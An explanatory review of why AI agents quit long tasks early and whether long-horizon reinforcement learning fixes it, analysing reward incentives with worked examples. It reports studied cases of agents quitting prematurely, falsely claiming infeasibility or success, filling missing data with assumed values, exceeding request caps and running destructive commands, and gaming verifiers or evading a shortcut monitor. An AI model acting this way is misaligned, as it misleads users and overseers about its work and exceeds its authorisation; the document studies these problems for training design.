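# Long-horizon reinforcement learning as a remedy for AI agents that quit early

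## Early quitting by AI agents and the case for training it away

AI agents often quit early, handing a task back to the user while there is still work they could do and are allowed to do. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reads the results until it ends its turn. One proposed remedy is long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which developers let agents attempt tasks that last for hours and reward them for the final result.

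In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 research tasks built from published papers. The instructions asked for a whole investigation, from hypothesis to written report. Each run had a four-hour limit, a computer on which to execute code, and no human to consult. On one task, the model qwen3.7-max quit after four turns and about 65 seconds. It wrote a hypothesis, rejected an alternative, stated what would prove the hypothesis wrong, announced that it was stopping, and closed with "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no experiment code and left the graded answer empty, so it scored 0.

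The task could be completed. Another model, claude-sonnet-5, used the same software to simulate 400 farmers over twelve seasons and wrote a complete paper. The paper was weak, scoring 0.1375 out of 1. Its main finding, a gap between private buyers and cooperatives, followed from numbers the agent had entered itself, as the agent admitted in the paper's review section. Each agent tried each task only once, so luck may explain part of the difference between the models' results.

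### How a run ends

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops or is stopped. Many papers call it a rollout or a trajectory. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that carries out tool calls, returns the results, manages memory and determines when the run is over. At each step, the model either calls another tool or ends its turn, with a plain reply or by calling a tool named "finish". Ending the turn returns control to the user, which is called a handback.

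An agent that hands control back early in a chat does little harm, because the user can type "go on", but in an unattended run nobody answers. Fei and colleagues describe a second qwen3.7-max run in which the agent started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what the user would like it to focus on next. The harness killed the unfinished job, and the run scored 0.

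Four kinds of ending look alike in a table of failures but need different fixes. In an early exit, such as the 65-second run, the agent itself ends the run with the task unsolved before its budget of time, steps or tokens runs out.

A false finish is an early exit in which the agent has done most of the work and wrongly judges it complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 46 command-line tasks into subtasks, scores each subtask between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average. It counts an early exit as a false finish if the average is at least 0.75 but short of a pass. On one task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 of their 90 minutes left. An agent that stops there needs to check its work better, whereas qwen3.7-max, which never claimed to have finished, needed to keep working.

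The agent may also end its turn by claiming that the task is infeasible because, for example, the data do not exist, the machine is too slow, or the tool does not work. Such a claim can be true, but if it is false, the agent has quit early, and the false claim can be hard to detect. In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the model glm-5.2 decided that strong image-restoration models were broken or impractically slow on its graphics card, when the stalls came from leftovers of processes that the agent had killed. It continued with a weaker model, but the same diagnosis in a closing message would have seemed like a good reason to stop. To confirm that each task is feasible, benchmark builders solve it themselves beforehand, with a reference solution that passes the grader.

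In a timeout, unlike an early exit, the agent is still working when it reaches a limit and the harness cuts it off. Timeouts made up about four fifths of the failures that Li and colleagues classified, and early exits a little under a fifth. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, notes that allowing more actions may help models that reach the limit but is unlikely to help models that stop before it.

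Published measures do not always distinguish between the ways a run can end. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines premature termination as a run whose last output fails to meet the task's end requirements. Read literally, that definition also includes runs stopped by a time limit. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole software repositories, counts an early termination when the agent calls "finish" in fewer than 100 turns, regardless of how much of the work is missing. The rates in these papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

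An agent is sometimes right to hand a task back. A handback is early only if feasible, authorised work remains, and an agent should stop and ask if its next step would spend money, delete files or use an account without the user's permission. It should also tell the user when information is missing. In another case from Fei and colleagues, the model minimax-m3 was pooling the results of published feeding trials when it found that one source presented its numbers in images that the tool could not read. It filled the gap with assumed values, labelled them a reconstruction, and reported effect sizes that were based partly on them. Handing the task back and explaining what was missing would have served the user better.

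That case points to the two main harms to weigh against any gain in persistence. Overreach is an action in pursuit of the task that exceeds what the user or operator authorised. An inflated success claim is a final report that claims more than the agent achieved or checked. A milder harm is wasted work. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits at once, and the other takes 40 more steps to rerun tests and reread its changes. Both get full marks, but every extra step uses computation and risks breaking code that already works.

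### Reinforcement learning in brief

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In an agent, it therefore assigns a probability to every possible next action, including ending the turn. The first stage of training fits these probabilities to a huge body of existing text. Developers then usually train the model to imitate examples of good answers, called demonstrations.

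Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. Developers have the model attempt the same task several times, and the runs differ because the model picks its actions partly at random. A verifier (a set of tests, a program or a judging model) scores how well each run did. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. The cycle repeats over many tasks.

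*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, gives the rule behind REINFORCE, one of the earliest such algorithms. The rule shifts the log-probability of the model's actions in proportion to R − b, where R is the run's score and b is a baseline, such as the average score of a group of runs. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, succeeding twice with a score of 1 and failing six times with a score of 0. The average is 0.25, so the rule weights every action in the two successful runs by +0.75 and every action in the six failed runs by −0.25.

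The rule raises or lowers the probability of all the actions in a run together. A pointless detour in a successful run therefore becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem, and a sensible hypothesis in a failed run becomes less likely along with the decision to stop after writing it. These errors tend to cancel only over many runs. If all eight runs fail, every R − b is zero and the task produces no update.

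What the score measures therefore matters a great deal. An outcome reward depends only on the final state of a run, and is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Partial credit rises with the share of the task's parts that the agent has completed by the end. The agent receives a milestone reward during the run, when it reaches a defined intermediate goal. All three are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the intended work.

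### Why agents might have learnt to stop

The case for long-horizon training starts from the fact that earlier training didn't reward models for continuing a task. When developers train a chat model on human preferences, the episode begins with one prompt and ends after one response, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a decision problem with a horizon of a single step. Only that response is scored. A tidy plan with an offer to continue can plausibly score well, and there is no later step at which doing the work would have scored better. The two qwen3.7-max handbacks look very much like behavior that is polite in a chat, carried over into an unattended run.

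Training on agent tasks adds further steps, though perhaps too few. According to *Tev* (2026), the large collections of agent tasks available for training contain short tasks, while long tasks exist only in small, hand-made test sets. If nearly every rewarded run ended within a few dozen steps, the model has had much more practice at finishing a job than at continuing when the end is still far off.

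Two findings fit this account. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built business tasks of increasing size. Among failed final answers, the share submitted with less than a quarter of the goals met and over half the tool calls unused rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest. More directly, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained with different horizon lengths. Models persisted too little at the shortest setting, 4K, productively at around 12K, and too much at 16K. On one simple task, the 16K model used 23.1 steps per run, against 13.0 for the 8K model, and succeeded less often. The training horizon therefore seems to affect when agents stop, and too long a horizon can make them persist too much.

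Agents may also quit early for reasons other than habit. *BABA-Bench* attributes most of its incomplete cases to agents not finding a route to the solution, even though the agents usually end those runs themselves. *NL2Repo-Bench* conjectures that one model, which reasons at length before acting, convinces itself that its work has passed checks that never took place. Fei and colleagues say they cannot rule out scarce resources as a cause of premature termination in general, though the run described at the start of this account had used less than half a percent of its time. The causes matter because the remedy affects them differently. If training only made agents stop less often, a stuck agent would run until it timed out instead of quitting early.

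The proposed remedy is to train agents on long-horizon tasks, which take hundreds of steps or from tens of minutes to many hours, and to reward the result. An agent that writes a good plan and stops there gets no reward. Training then makes early stopping less likely whenever other runs at the same task get further and score higher. *Marathoner* (2026) applies this approach to an open model. Its developers generate very long tasks, fine-tune the model on selected runs, and then apply reinforcement learning with a bonus for the later stages of the work. *KLong* (2026) also trains an open agent for tasks that exceed the usual limits of memory and time, and reports that it clearly beats strong rivals on long benchmarks. Higher scores do not by themselves show that an agent quits early less often, since it can also improve by working faster or making fewer mistakes.

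Long runs make training harder. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) stresses that they delay evidence of whether an attempt is succeeding, so developers must run hours of computation before they get a single score. When success is rare, many groups of runs will contain no successes, and an all-or-nothing reward then gives the model no information about how to improve.

Developers can also tell the agent in its prompt to keep going, or have the harness restart it whenever it stops, and it is easy to mistake the effects of these measures for the effects of training. The rest of the harness also matters. *PARC* (2025) attributes its gains on long tasks to the design of the agent, with the underlying models unchanged.

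### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish which behaviour a reward encourages, and therefore the direction in which training tends to change a model, but not how large the change will be or whether a model that has learnt persistence on coding tasks will also persist on other kinds of task.

To establish causes, researchers need a controlled experiment in which they train copies of one model the same way except for one factor, such as the reward or the length of the tasks. Training is expensive, so these experiments tend to be small. For instance, the finding that the 16K model did worse on a simple task is based on three successes in eight attempts, compared with five in eight.

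Benchmarks measure how often agents stop early on a given set of tasks, with a given harness and definition of stopping, but they rarely show why. Comparing successive models on the same benchmark adds a trend over time. However, a developer may change the model's size, data, rewards and recommended harness all at once between two releases, and the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Developers know what they changed, so their reports can be more informative about causes, although they choose what to publish.

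The 65-second run shows that a capable model, with hours left and nothing blocking it, can stop after the first stage of a job. Fei and colleagues say that, in case studies generally, a few runs in one domain show that a failure occurs, but not how often, in which systems, or whether better engineering would remove it.

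## What a reward for the final outcome teaches about stopping

Training on final results discourages early quitting only when quitting earns less reward than continuing. It often does, but some common training setups remove or reverse the difference. The same reasoning about rewards also predicts that agents will overreach and exaggerate their success.

### Stopping as one of the agent's actions

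In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent whose commands include "submit", which ends the run. The agent earns the basic reward, an outcome reward, if its final patch (the proposed change to the code) passes the project's tests. The agent chooses when to submit, so training can change that choice like any other. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that in text generation the model decides when its response ends, so the length of an episode is a product of training.

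At any moment, stopping has an expected reward S, the probability that the verifier accepts the work as it stands. Continuing has an expected reward C, the probability that the verifier accepts the work at the end of the run. Outcome training pushes the agent towards the option with the higher expected reward. When qwen3.7-max quit after 65 seconds with an empty answer, S was 0. Under an outcome reward, even a 5% chance of success would have made continuing the better choice, because the reward doesn't depend on how long the run takes.

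C depends on what the agent would do if it continued. If it would only write a second plan and quit two steps later, C is also close to 0, and the first decision to quit loses almost no reward. Training can favour continuing only once some runs that continue succeed.

### How training compares runs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, estimates these values by comparing several runs of the same task. It gives each run an advantage:

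advantage = (run's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

This is the R − b of the REINFORCE rule, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Four runs quit early and fail, two persist and fail, and two persist and succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Runs | Reward | Advantage of each run |
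|---|---|---|
| 4 quit and fail | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 persist and fail | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 persist and succeed | 1 | +1.73 |

The four persistent runs average +0.58 and the four that quit average −0.58, so training makes quitting less likely. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general formulas in *Explore More, Drift Less*. When k of n runs succeed, each success gets √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)).

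The calculation does not include whether a run stopped early. Training reinforces persistence only because persistent runs succeeded half the time and runs that quit early never did. If both had succeeded equally often, the average advantage would be zero for each.

GRPO, like REINFORCE, treats all of a run's actions alike. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this for agents that act over many turns. Training therefore discourages the actions in the two runs that persisted and failed as strongly as those in the runs that quit. The successful runs also end with a decision to stop. Training makes stopping more likely after finished work and less likely straight after a plan, if the model can tell these situations apart. An agent that misjudges whether its work is complete can still produce false finishes.

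To test this account, researchers could sample runs before training and find the tasks on which runs that persist score higher than runs that stop early. Training should then reduce early exits most on those tasks, and the account would be wrong if it didn't reduce them there. If early exits became just as much rarer on tasks where persistence had brought no advantage, the cause would probably be something else, such as a general drift towards longer outputs.

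Golubev and colleagues doubled the maximum number of turns in the second stage of training, and both the average number of steps and the number of runs ending in "submit" grew. This is consistent with the idea that a reward for the final outcome affects when agents stop. But the researchers also lengthened the context, chose harder problems and changed other settings, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from the reward.

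### When every run fails

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model isn't updated, as under REINFORCE. Training then penalizes quitting after a minute no more than narrowly failing after four hours.

This happens often. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics, all runs failed or all succeeded in 28 to 45% of groups. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that all-fail groups wasted about 16 of 40 training iterations when models learning to prove theorems were rewarded only for the outcome.

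Pu and colleagues give the probability that a group of n runs contains both successes and failures as 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, if each run succeeds independently with probability p. For a hard task with p = 0.05, this is 34% with eight runs and 81% with 32.

The formula implies that the more often a model quits, the less often training produces any evidence against quitting. For example, a model might succeed in half of the runs in which it persists. If it persists in half of all runs, p is 0.25 and 90% of groups of eight are mixed. If it persists in only 5% of runs, p is 0.025 and 18% of groups are mixed.

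Larger groups help because they are more likely to include at least one successful run. Pu and colleagues used 32 runs per task on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and groups in which every run failed disappeared within about ten training steps. A version with eight runs per task scored 16.4 percentage points lower at the end, but it had also trained on only a quarter as many runs, so the gap overstates the effect of having both successes and failures in a group.

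Even a group with both successes and failures can give a misleading training signal. When one run in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a single lucky run has far more influence on the update than any other run. If that run happened to be short, training favours short runs on that task.

When all runs succeed, the advantages are again zero. An outcome reward therefore doesn't discourage an agent from spending 40 steps rechecking a finished solution, unless the extra steps sometimes break it.

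A clean test of the prediction would be to train a model only on tasks it always fails. Any systematic change in quitting would contradict the prediction. Tests on a normal mixture of tasks are harder to interpret, because persistence learnt on solvable tasks may carry over to tasks the model always fails.

### When stopping early scores better

A limit on time or steps can make C smaller than S. Pu and colleagues give 0 to runs that reach the turn limit because of something the agent did, such as writing an infinite loop. Suppose a half-finished solution has a 30% chance of passing now. More work would raise that to 60%, but the agent has only a 40% chance of finishing before the limit, and it scores 0 if it doesn't. Continuing is then worth C = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and stopping now is worth S = 0.30.

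Comparing runs within a group favors wrapping up early when those runs pass more often. If four runs wrap up and one passes, while four continue and run out of time, the early finishers get an average advantage of +0.38 and the others −0.38. Wrapping up may be sensible under that time limit, but it becomes early quitting if the agent still does it when a user gives it ten times as long. Runs that are cut off can also get a zero after solving the problem. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that about 24% of cut-off runs with no submission had already solved it.

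Penalties for long runs have a similar effect. Golubev and colleagues penalize only runs that exceed a threshold number of steps, and the penalty rises linearly to 1 at the maximum length. For example, with a threshold of 50 steps and a maximum of 100, a 75-step run loses 0.5. An agent that expects to need 75 steps would therefore do better on average by quitting immediately and scoring 0, unless its chance of success exceeds 50%.

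Some developers instead discard runs that exceed the limit. If the two persistent failures in the first example were such runs, six runs would remain. The successes would get +1.41 and the quitters −0.71. Training would still discourage quitting, but it would no longer discourage getting stuck. Golubev and colleagues warn that removing over-long runs from training can make repetitive loops more frequent, because such runs are often loops.

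Researchers could train copies of one model under different limits on run length. If runs that reach the limit score zero, an agent that can track its budget should tend to stop shortly before the limit it was trained with, so copies trained with longer limits should stop later. If the stopping points don't change with the limit, the prediction is wrong.

A shallow verifier also rewards early stopping, because S is the probability that the verifier accepts the work, which may differ from the probability that the work is done. Suppose a user asks for a repaired program and updated documentation, but the verifier runs only one test. Once the test passes, S is 1. Further work cannot raise the score and might break the program, so the agent scores best by stopping immediately, however much work remains.

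In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to repair an artifact and publish evidence that the repair worked. The reward depended on the published reports, and the agents raised their score by manipulating them. The reported score approached its maximum while actual repair declined. This result supports the general point about verifiers more than the prediction about when agents stop. To test that prediction, researchers would need to train one copy of a model with a shallow verifier and another with a thorough one. If both copies stopped at the same stage of the work, the prediction would be wrong.

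### Why the same reward permits overreach

Under an outcome reward, two runs that reach the same final state get the same score, even if one used only permitted tools and the other used a password it had no right to use. If the unauthorised route succeeds more often, training favours it for the same reason it favours persistence. Suppose four runs stay within their permissions and one succeeds, while four others exceed them and three succeed. Each success gets +1 and each failure −1, so the authorised runs average −0.5 and the unauthorised runs +0.5.

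Training against quitting can also discourage an agent from stopping when it should. Suppose an agent needs a file it may not open without permission. It should hand the task back and ask. Nobody answers in an unattended training run, so asking scores 0, the same as quitting early. If there is no authorised workaround, opening the file is the only action with any chance of a reward. A handback scores 0 whether or not the user would have wanted it.

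Li and Shi compared two ways of training a model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Their software flagged destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories, as violations. Models trained on the outcome alone committed 3.71 violations per run, against 0.66 for models that were also penalized for each violation. Their success rates were 12% and 10% respectively, a gap well within the variation between training runs, so the outcome score did not reflect the large difference in harm. Because the experiment compared only trained models, it does not show that outcome training made the original model more destructive.

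Shen measured agents' behaviour before and after training. In one task, agents completed computing jobs on a local machine and through an external service, with a stated cap on external requests. They could meet the basic goal within the cap, but exceeding it let them complete more work and earn a higher reward. The original model broke the cap in 27.1% of 48 attempts. After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 75.0%. Verified work rose from 0.68 to 0.91 of the total, so output alone would have shown an improvement.

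Shen designed the tasks so that violations were rewarded, and the main experiments use one small model. They show what training does when such a conflict exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training data. The rarity of conflicts may offer only limited protection. After equally long training, the rate of rewarded violations was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict and 81.3% when all of them did. Further training on the one-quarter mixture raised the rate to 97.9%.

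The prediction would be wrong if outcome training left violations unchanged on tasks where they clearly raise the chance of success. If violations rose just as much on tasks where they gave no advantage, the incentive would be a poor explanation for the rise.

### Why a bluff scores at least as well as an honest report

Suppose the agent cannot do the task. It scores 0 if it admits this, and also if it makes a sincere attempt and fails. If it bluffs, by submitting work it has reason to think is wrong and claiming success, its expected score is the chance that the verifier accepts the work. Bluffing therefore never has a lower expected score than honesty, and it has a higher one whenever the verifier might accept the work.

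*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a related result for question answering. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Golubev and colleagues likewise write that their reward encourages a coding agent to submit a patch "at any cost", and that agents in real use must learn when to abstain.

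Suppose four runs admit failure and four bluff, and the verifier accepts one of the bluffs. The average advantage is +0.38 for the bluffs and −0.38 for the honest reports. If the verifier catches every bluff, all eight runs score 0, so training no longer rewards bluffing, but it doesn't reward honesty either.

Many verifiers test files but not the agent's closing message, so a false claim in that message doesn't directly affect the score. But when a run succeeds, training also reinforces its closing "all tests pass", and the model may learn to end failed runs the same way, even though the statement is false there. Wang and colleagues found something loosely similar in small models trained on simple games, where some runs earned high rewards despite incoherent or invented reasoning.

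Developers could reward agents for honestly reporting failure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested this idea on question answering, giving 1 for a correct answer or stated uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of one set of short questions, where before it had rarely abstained. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

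Rewarding honest reports of failure can bring back the problem of quitting early. If such a report earns 0.3, the agent does best to give up whenever its chance of success is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in question answering, where the size of the reward for abstaining controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Developers could reward only correct reports that a task is impossible, but the verifier would then have to identify the impossible tasks.

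Researchers could test the bluffing prediction by adding impossible tasks to the training set and varying how often the verifier wrongly marks them as solved. If the prediction is right, agents should falsely claim success more often as the verifier's error rate rises.

### How real training departs from the simple case

The original GRPO objective divides each run's contribution by its length. In the first example, if a run that quits has 500 tokens and a successful run has 50,000, training discourages each token in the quitting run about 33 times as strongly as it encourages each token in the successful one. This penalises quick quitting severely, but it also gives short successes more weight than long ones and barely penalises long failures, so the net effect on stopping could go either way. Pu and colleagues argue that it steers models towards short runs, and they weight every token equally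 instead. Their model scored 5.4 points lower with the original averaging, based on one training run for each version.

The method also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, to keep training stable. This could preserve part of an old habit of quitting early, though the penalty is small.

Other developers add further terms to the reward, as do Pu and colleagues in a second experiment. For software repair, they give −0.2 to runs that crash, time out or produce no usable patch, and 0 to runs whose patch fails the tests. If all eight runs in a group fail, four without a patch and four with a wrong one, dividing by the small standard deviation turns the gap of 0.2 into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those between success and failure when half the group succeeds. Quitting without a patch is now penalized even if every run fails. Unfortunately, an agent that honestly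 admits failure is penalized too, and scores lower than one that submits a patch it knows to be wrong.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on text and images, penalises failed runs that stop after very few tool calls. But the total reward cannot fall below zero, so the penalty has no effect on a run that earned no partial credit or bonus. The method subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small. Some other additions to the reward, such as potential-based shaping, leave the best course of action unchanged.

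Penalties for breaking rules can reverse the incentive to overreach. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines the reward as task success minus a fixed amount for each violation, although it uses this reward to select runs for imitation. Shen shows that a single penalty per run must exceed the most a violation can add to the reward. Adding such a penalty in the capped-request task cut violations to 8.3%. Verified work under the cap was 0.69, about the same as before training, but it reached 0.97 when the agent was allowed more requests.

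Such penalties can also bring quitting back. When every run of a task fails, the penalty may be the only difference between the runs' rewards, and an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. If four failed runs quit without breaking a rule and four persist but break one rule each, a penalty added to the run's reward gives the quitters +1 and the others −1. When Li and Shi trained models on a penalty with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition. Their full method keeps the outcome reward, gives credit for following the rules, and starts with a few demonstrations of compliant work.

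## Building multi-hour tasks that a program can grade

To reward an agent for finishing hours of work, developers need tasks that take hours and a program that can score the result. Flaws in the tasks or the program change what the agent learns about when to stop.

### The parts of a task

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) extends the earlier benchmark of 46 command-line tasks. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, configuration settings and a verifier. The instruction is the agent's only description of the task.

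A container is an isolated software environment that holds the task's code, data and tools. Each run needs its own because whatever the agent edits or installs stays there for the rest of the run. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs such environments for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the paper's example, the settings limit the agent to four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and let it download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. The agent loses the environment after five idle minutes.

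Besides the time limit, the model's context window constrains a run. It caps how much text the model can take in at once, and a run of several hours can produce far more than that.

Agents can usually run some tests while they work. If the same tests determined the reward, an agent could write code that handled only those cases. *SpecBench* (2026) therefore gives each task both visible and hidden tests. For a database task, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and the hidden tests check them in combination. The benchmark uses the gap between the two scores to measure reward hacking, although honest work with an overlooked bug would also produce a gap. In both cases, an agent that treats passing the visible tests as proof of completion stops too soon.

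The verifier also needs protection from the agent. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep building on their own code, the verifier runs in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. Most of its verifiers retest features from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass a new step by breaking old work. When the step is to make a library faster, the reward is 1 if the outputs are correct and the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

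A reference solution confirms that the verifier accepts at least one correct answer. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) builds tasks from past changes to public software and requires each verifier to reject the code from before the change and accept the code from after it. A verifier that meets this requirement can still accept a wrong solution or reject an unusual correct one.

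Bad tasks can look like hard tasks. When the Qwen Team sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them, tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common in the group the model never solved. An agent that stopped and explained the fault would still score 0 under an outcome reward.

### KLong and the reproduction of research papers

*KLong* combines these parts to train an agent to read a machine-learning paper, write code for its method and run the experiments. The training targets PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers. A judging model compares the agent's code with a rubric, a tree of specific requirements that the paper's original authors wrote.

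The developers automatically built thousands of similar tasks for training. A search agent collected papers from the past five years of leading machine-learning conferences, and a filter selected them for quality and impact. Another agent read each paper and its official code and wrote a rubric. The pipeline also blocked the address of the official code so that the agent in training could not copy the code.

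The model first learnt from demonstrations. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the developers kept its better runs. These runs were too long for the trained model's context window, so the developers cut each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece starts with the task description and the steps in which Claude read the paper, followed by a later stretch of the work.

Reinforcement learning came next. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so the developers cut runs off after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. An open judging model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the code against the rubric. The score gives partial credit, so a run that reaches the limit does not drop to 0, and the agent has less reason to stop early.

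| Training completed | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Plus demonstrations cut into pieces | 55.92 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Plus the 4-hour stage | 58.65 |
| Plus the 6-hour stage | 62.59 |

The final score was 11.28 points higher than that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model roughly ten times as large. It was lower than the 69.75 scored by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had supplied the demonstrations.

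Most of the gain came from imitating demonstrations, which added 17.29 points, while reinforcement learning added 6.67. The demonstrations also raised the average number of turns per run from about 115 to 733 and the average running time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. The gain in the six-hour stage may come from the longer limit or from the extra training, since the model had already been through the other two stages.

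*KLong* also changed the harness so that, early in the work, the agent could not use the tool that ends a run. The agent could not have quit then whatever it had learnt, so its long runs don't by themselves show that training stopped it from quitting early.

Reinforcement learning improved the agent only slightly on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the agent solved 314 of 500 problems, compared with 304 after training on the demonstrations alone. It solved 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. In 22 machine-learning competitions, which each model entered once, the number of results above the human median rose from five to six. The agent lost a bronze medal in one contest but gained a gold in another.

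### Verifiers that are scalable, faithful and robust

Reinforcement learning in *KLong* depends entirely on a judging model and a rubric written by another agent. *KLong* compares this combination with PaperBench's official judge and human-written rubrics on three models. Its own judge and rubrics gave higher scores but ranked the models in the same order. Three models are too few to show that the judge would remain reliable when an agent trains on its scores.

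*The Verification Horizon* proposes that a verifier must be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is practical for scoring training runs in bulk. A faithful one gives scores that reflect what the user actually wants. A robust one stays faithful on unusual work and while an agent learns to raise its score.

Existing grading methods tend to fall short on one of three things, which are scalability, fidelity to what the user wants, and resistance to being fooled. Unit tests, short programs that check particular functions, scale well and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only part of what the user wants. Judging models can assess more of what the user wants, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers can judge the work faithfully and are hard to fool, but they cannot review thousands of repositories.

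The Qwen Team goes further and argues that no fixed verifier can stay effective. Users rarely state everything they want, and often notice an omission only when they see a bad result. Every verifier therefore only approximates the user's intention. As the agent improves, it finds more ways to exploit the difference, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier.

Its experiment on software repair supports this. The team trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Without the monitor, 28.57% of attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests while using a flagged shortcut. With it, the figure was 0.56%, and the share that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor was used to flag shortcuts in these results, so any that the agent had learnt to hide from it would have counted as clean passes.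 The claim about all fixed verifiers is also broader than this evidence. A program that checks formal proofs may stay reliable because the user's requirement is already exact.

For long tasks, the Qwen Team uses another agent as the verifier. This agent turns a software project's specification into a checklist, tests the finished code against it and gives an overall score. To evaluate the verifier, the team compared its scores with results from the original test suites on projects that several models had written for the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, the repository-writing benchmark.

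The verifying agents also did incomplete work. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions and missed that the whole program failed to start. Some repaired the code before grading it, reran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures. With better instructions, the verifier picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Longer and stricter instructions then lowered the rate to 59.6%.

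The best verifying model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best project 70.4% of the time and was the most consistent across repeated evaluations. But the projects it rated as passing (8 points or more) had an average unit-test score of only 0.615 out of 1. If a developer used that threshold as an outcome reward, agents could often collect the full reward for unfinished work, which would encourage false finishes.

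The team instead used a verifying agent to select runs for fine-tuning. On a test of repository writing, a model trained on 9,139 selected runs scored 23.52, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen runs scored 21.61. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 runs, without selection, scored 24.75. The verifier therefore helped when the amount of data was fixed, but more data and longer training made up for its absence. Reinforcement learning would place greater demands on the verifier, because a model would have almost no difference to learn from if good and bad runs received similar scores.

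The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes using one model both to do hard-to-check tasks and to judge the results against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model at both. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that overlooks a requirement while working may overlook it again while judging.

### Generating tasks automatically

Li and colleagues avoid much of the judging problem by starting from programs that already work. They choose a scientific or engineering program, such as one that processes laser scans or simulates room acoustics, and run it under varied settings. The agent sees six examples of the program's behaviour but not its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier tests the agent's program on three hidden cases. The correct answers come from the original program, so nobody has to write them by hand.

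This method produced 30 new tasks. For every task in the benchmark, the reference solution must score full marks on all hidden cases, and the starting files must leave real work to do. A language model also checks that the instruction gives enough information to pass the verifier without revealing hidden answers.

Partial credit on these tasks comes from a six-stage scale. Across 15 models, the average score was 0.653 on this scale but 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading. Pass-or-fail grading therefore misses a lot of partial progress, though that alone does not show which reward trains agents better.

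The generated tasks were easier for the strongest agent than the rest of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored at least 0.95 on 24 of the 30 generated tasks and took a median of 26 minutes to solve one. The other 47 tasks came almost entirely from the original hand-built benchmark, and it reached that score on 13 of them. Automation can supply many tasks, but developers who want to teach an agent to work for hours will need source programs that are much harder to reproduce.

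Running the tasks also exposed three defects in the grading software that had stopped some tasks from producing a score. The team added safeguards against leftover grading files and leaks of hidden data. In training, such faults would penalise good work or reward an agent for finding leaked answers.

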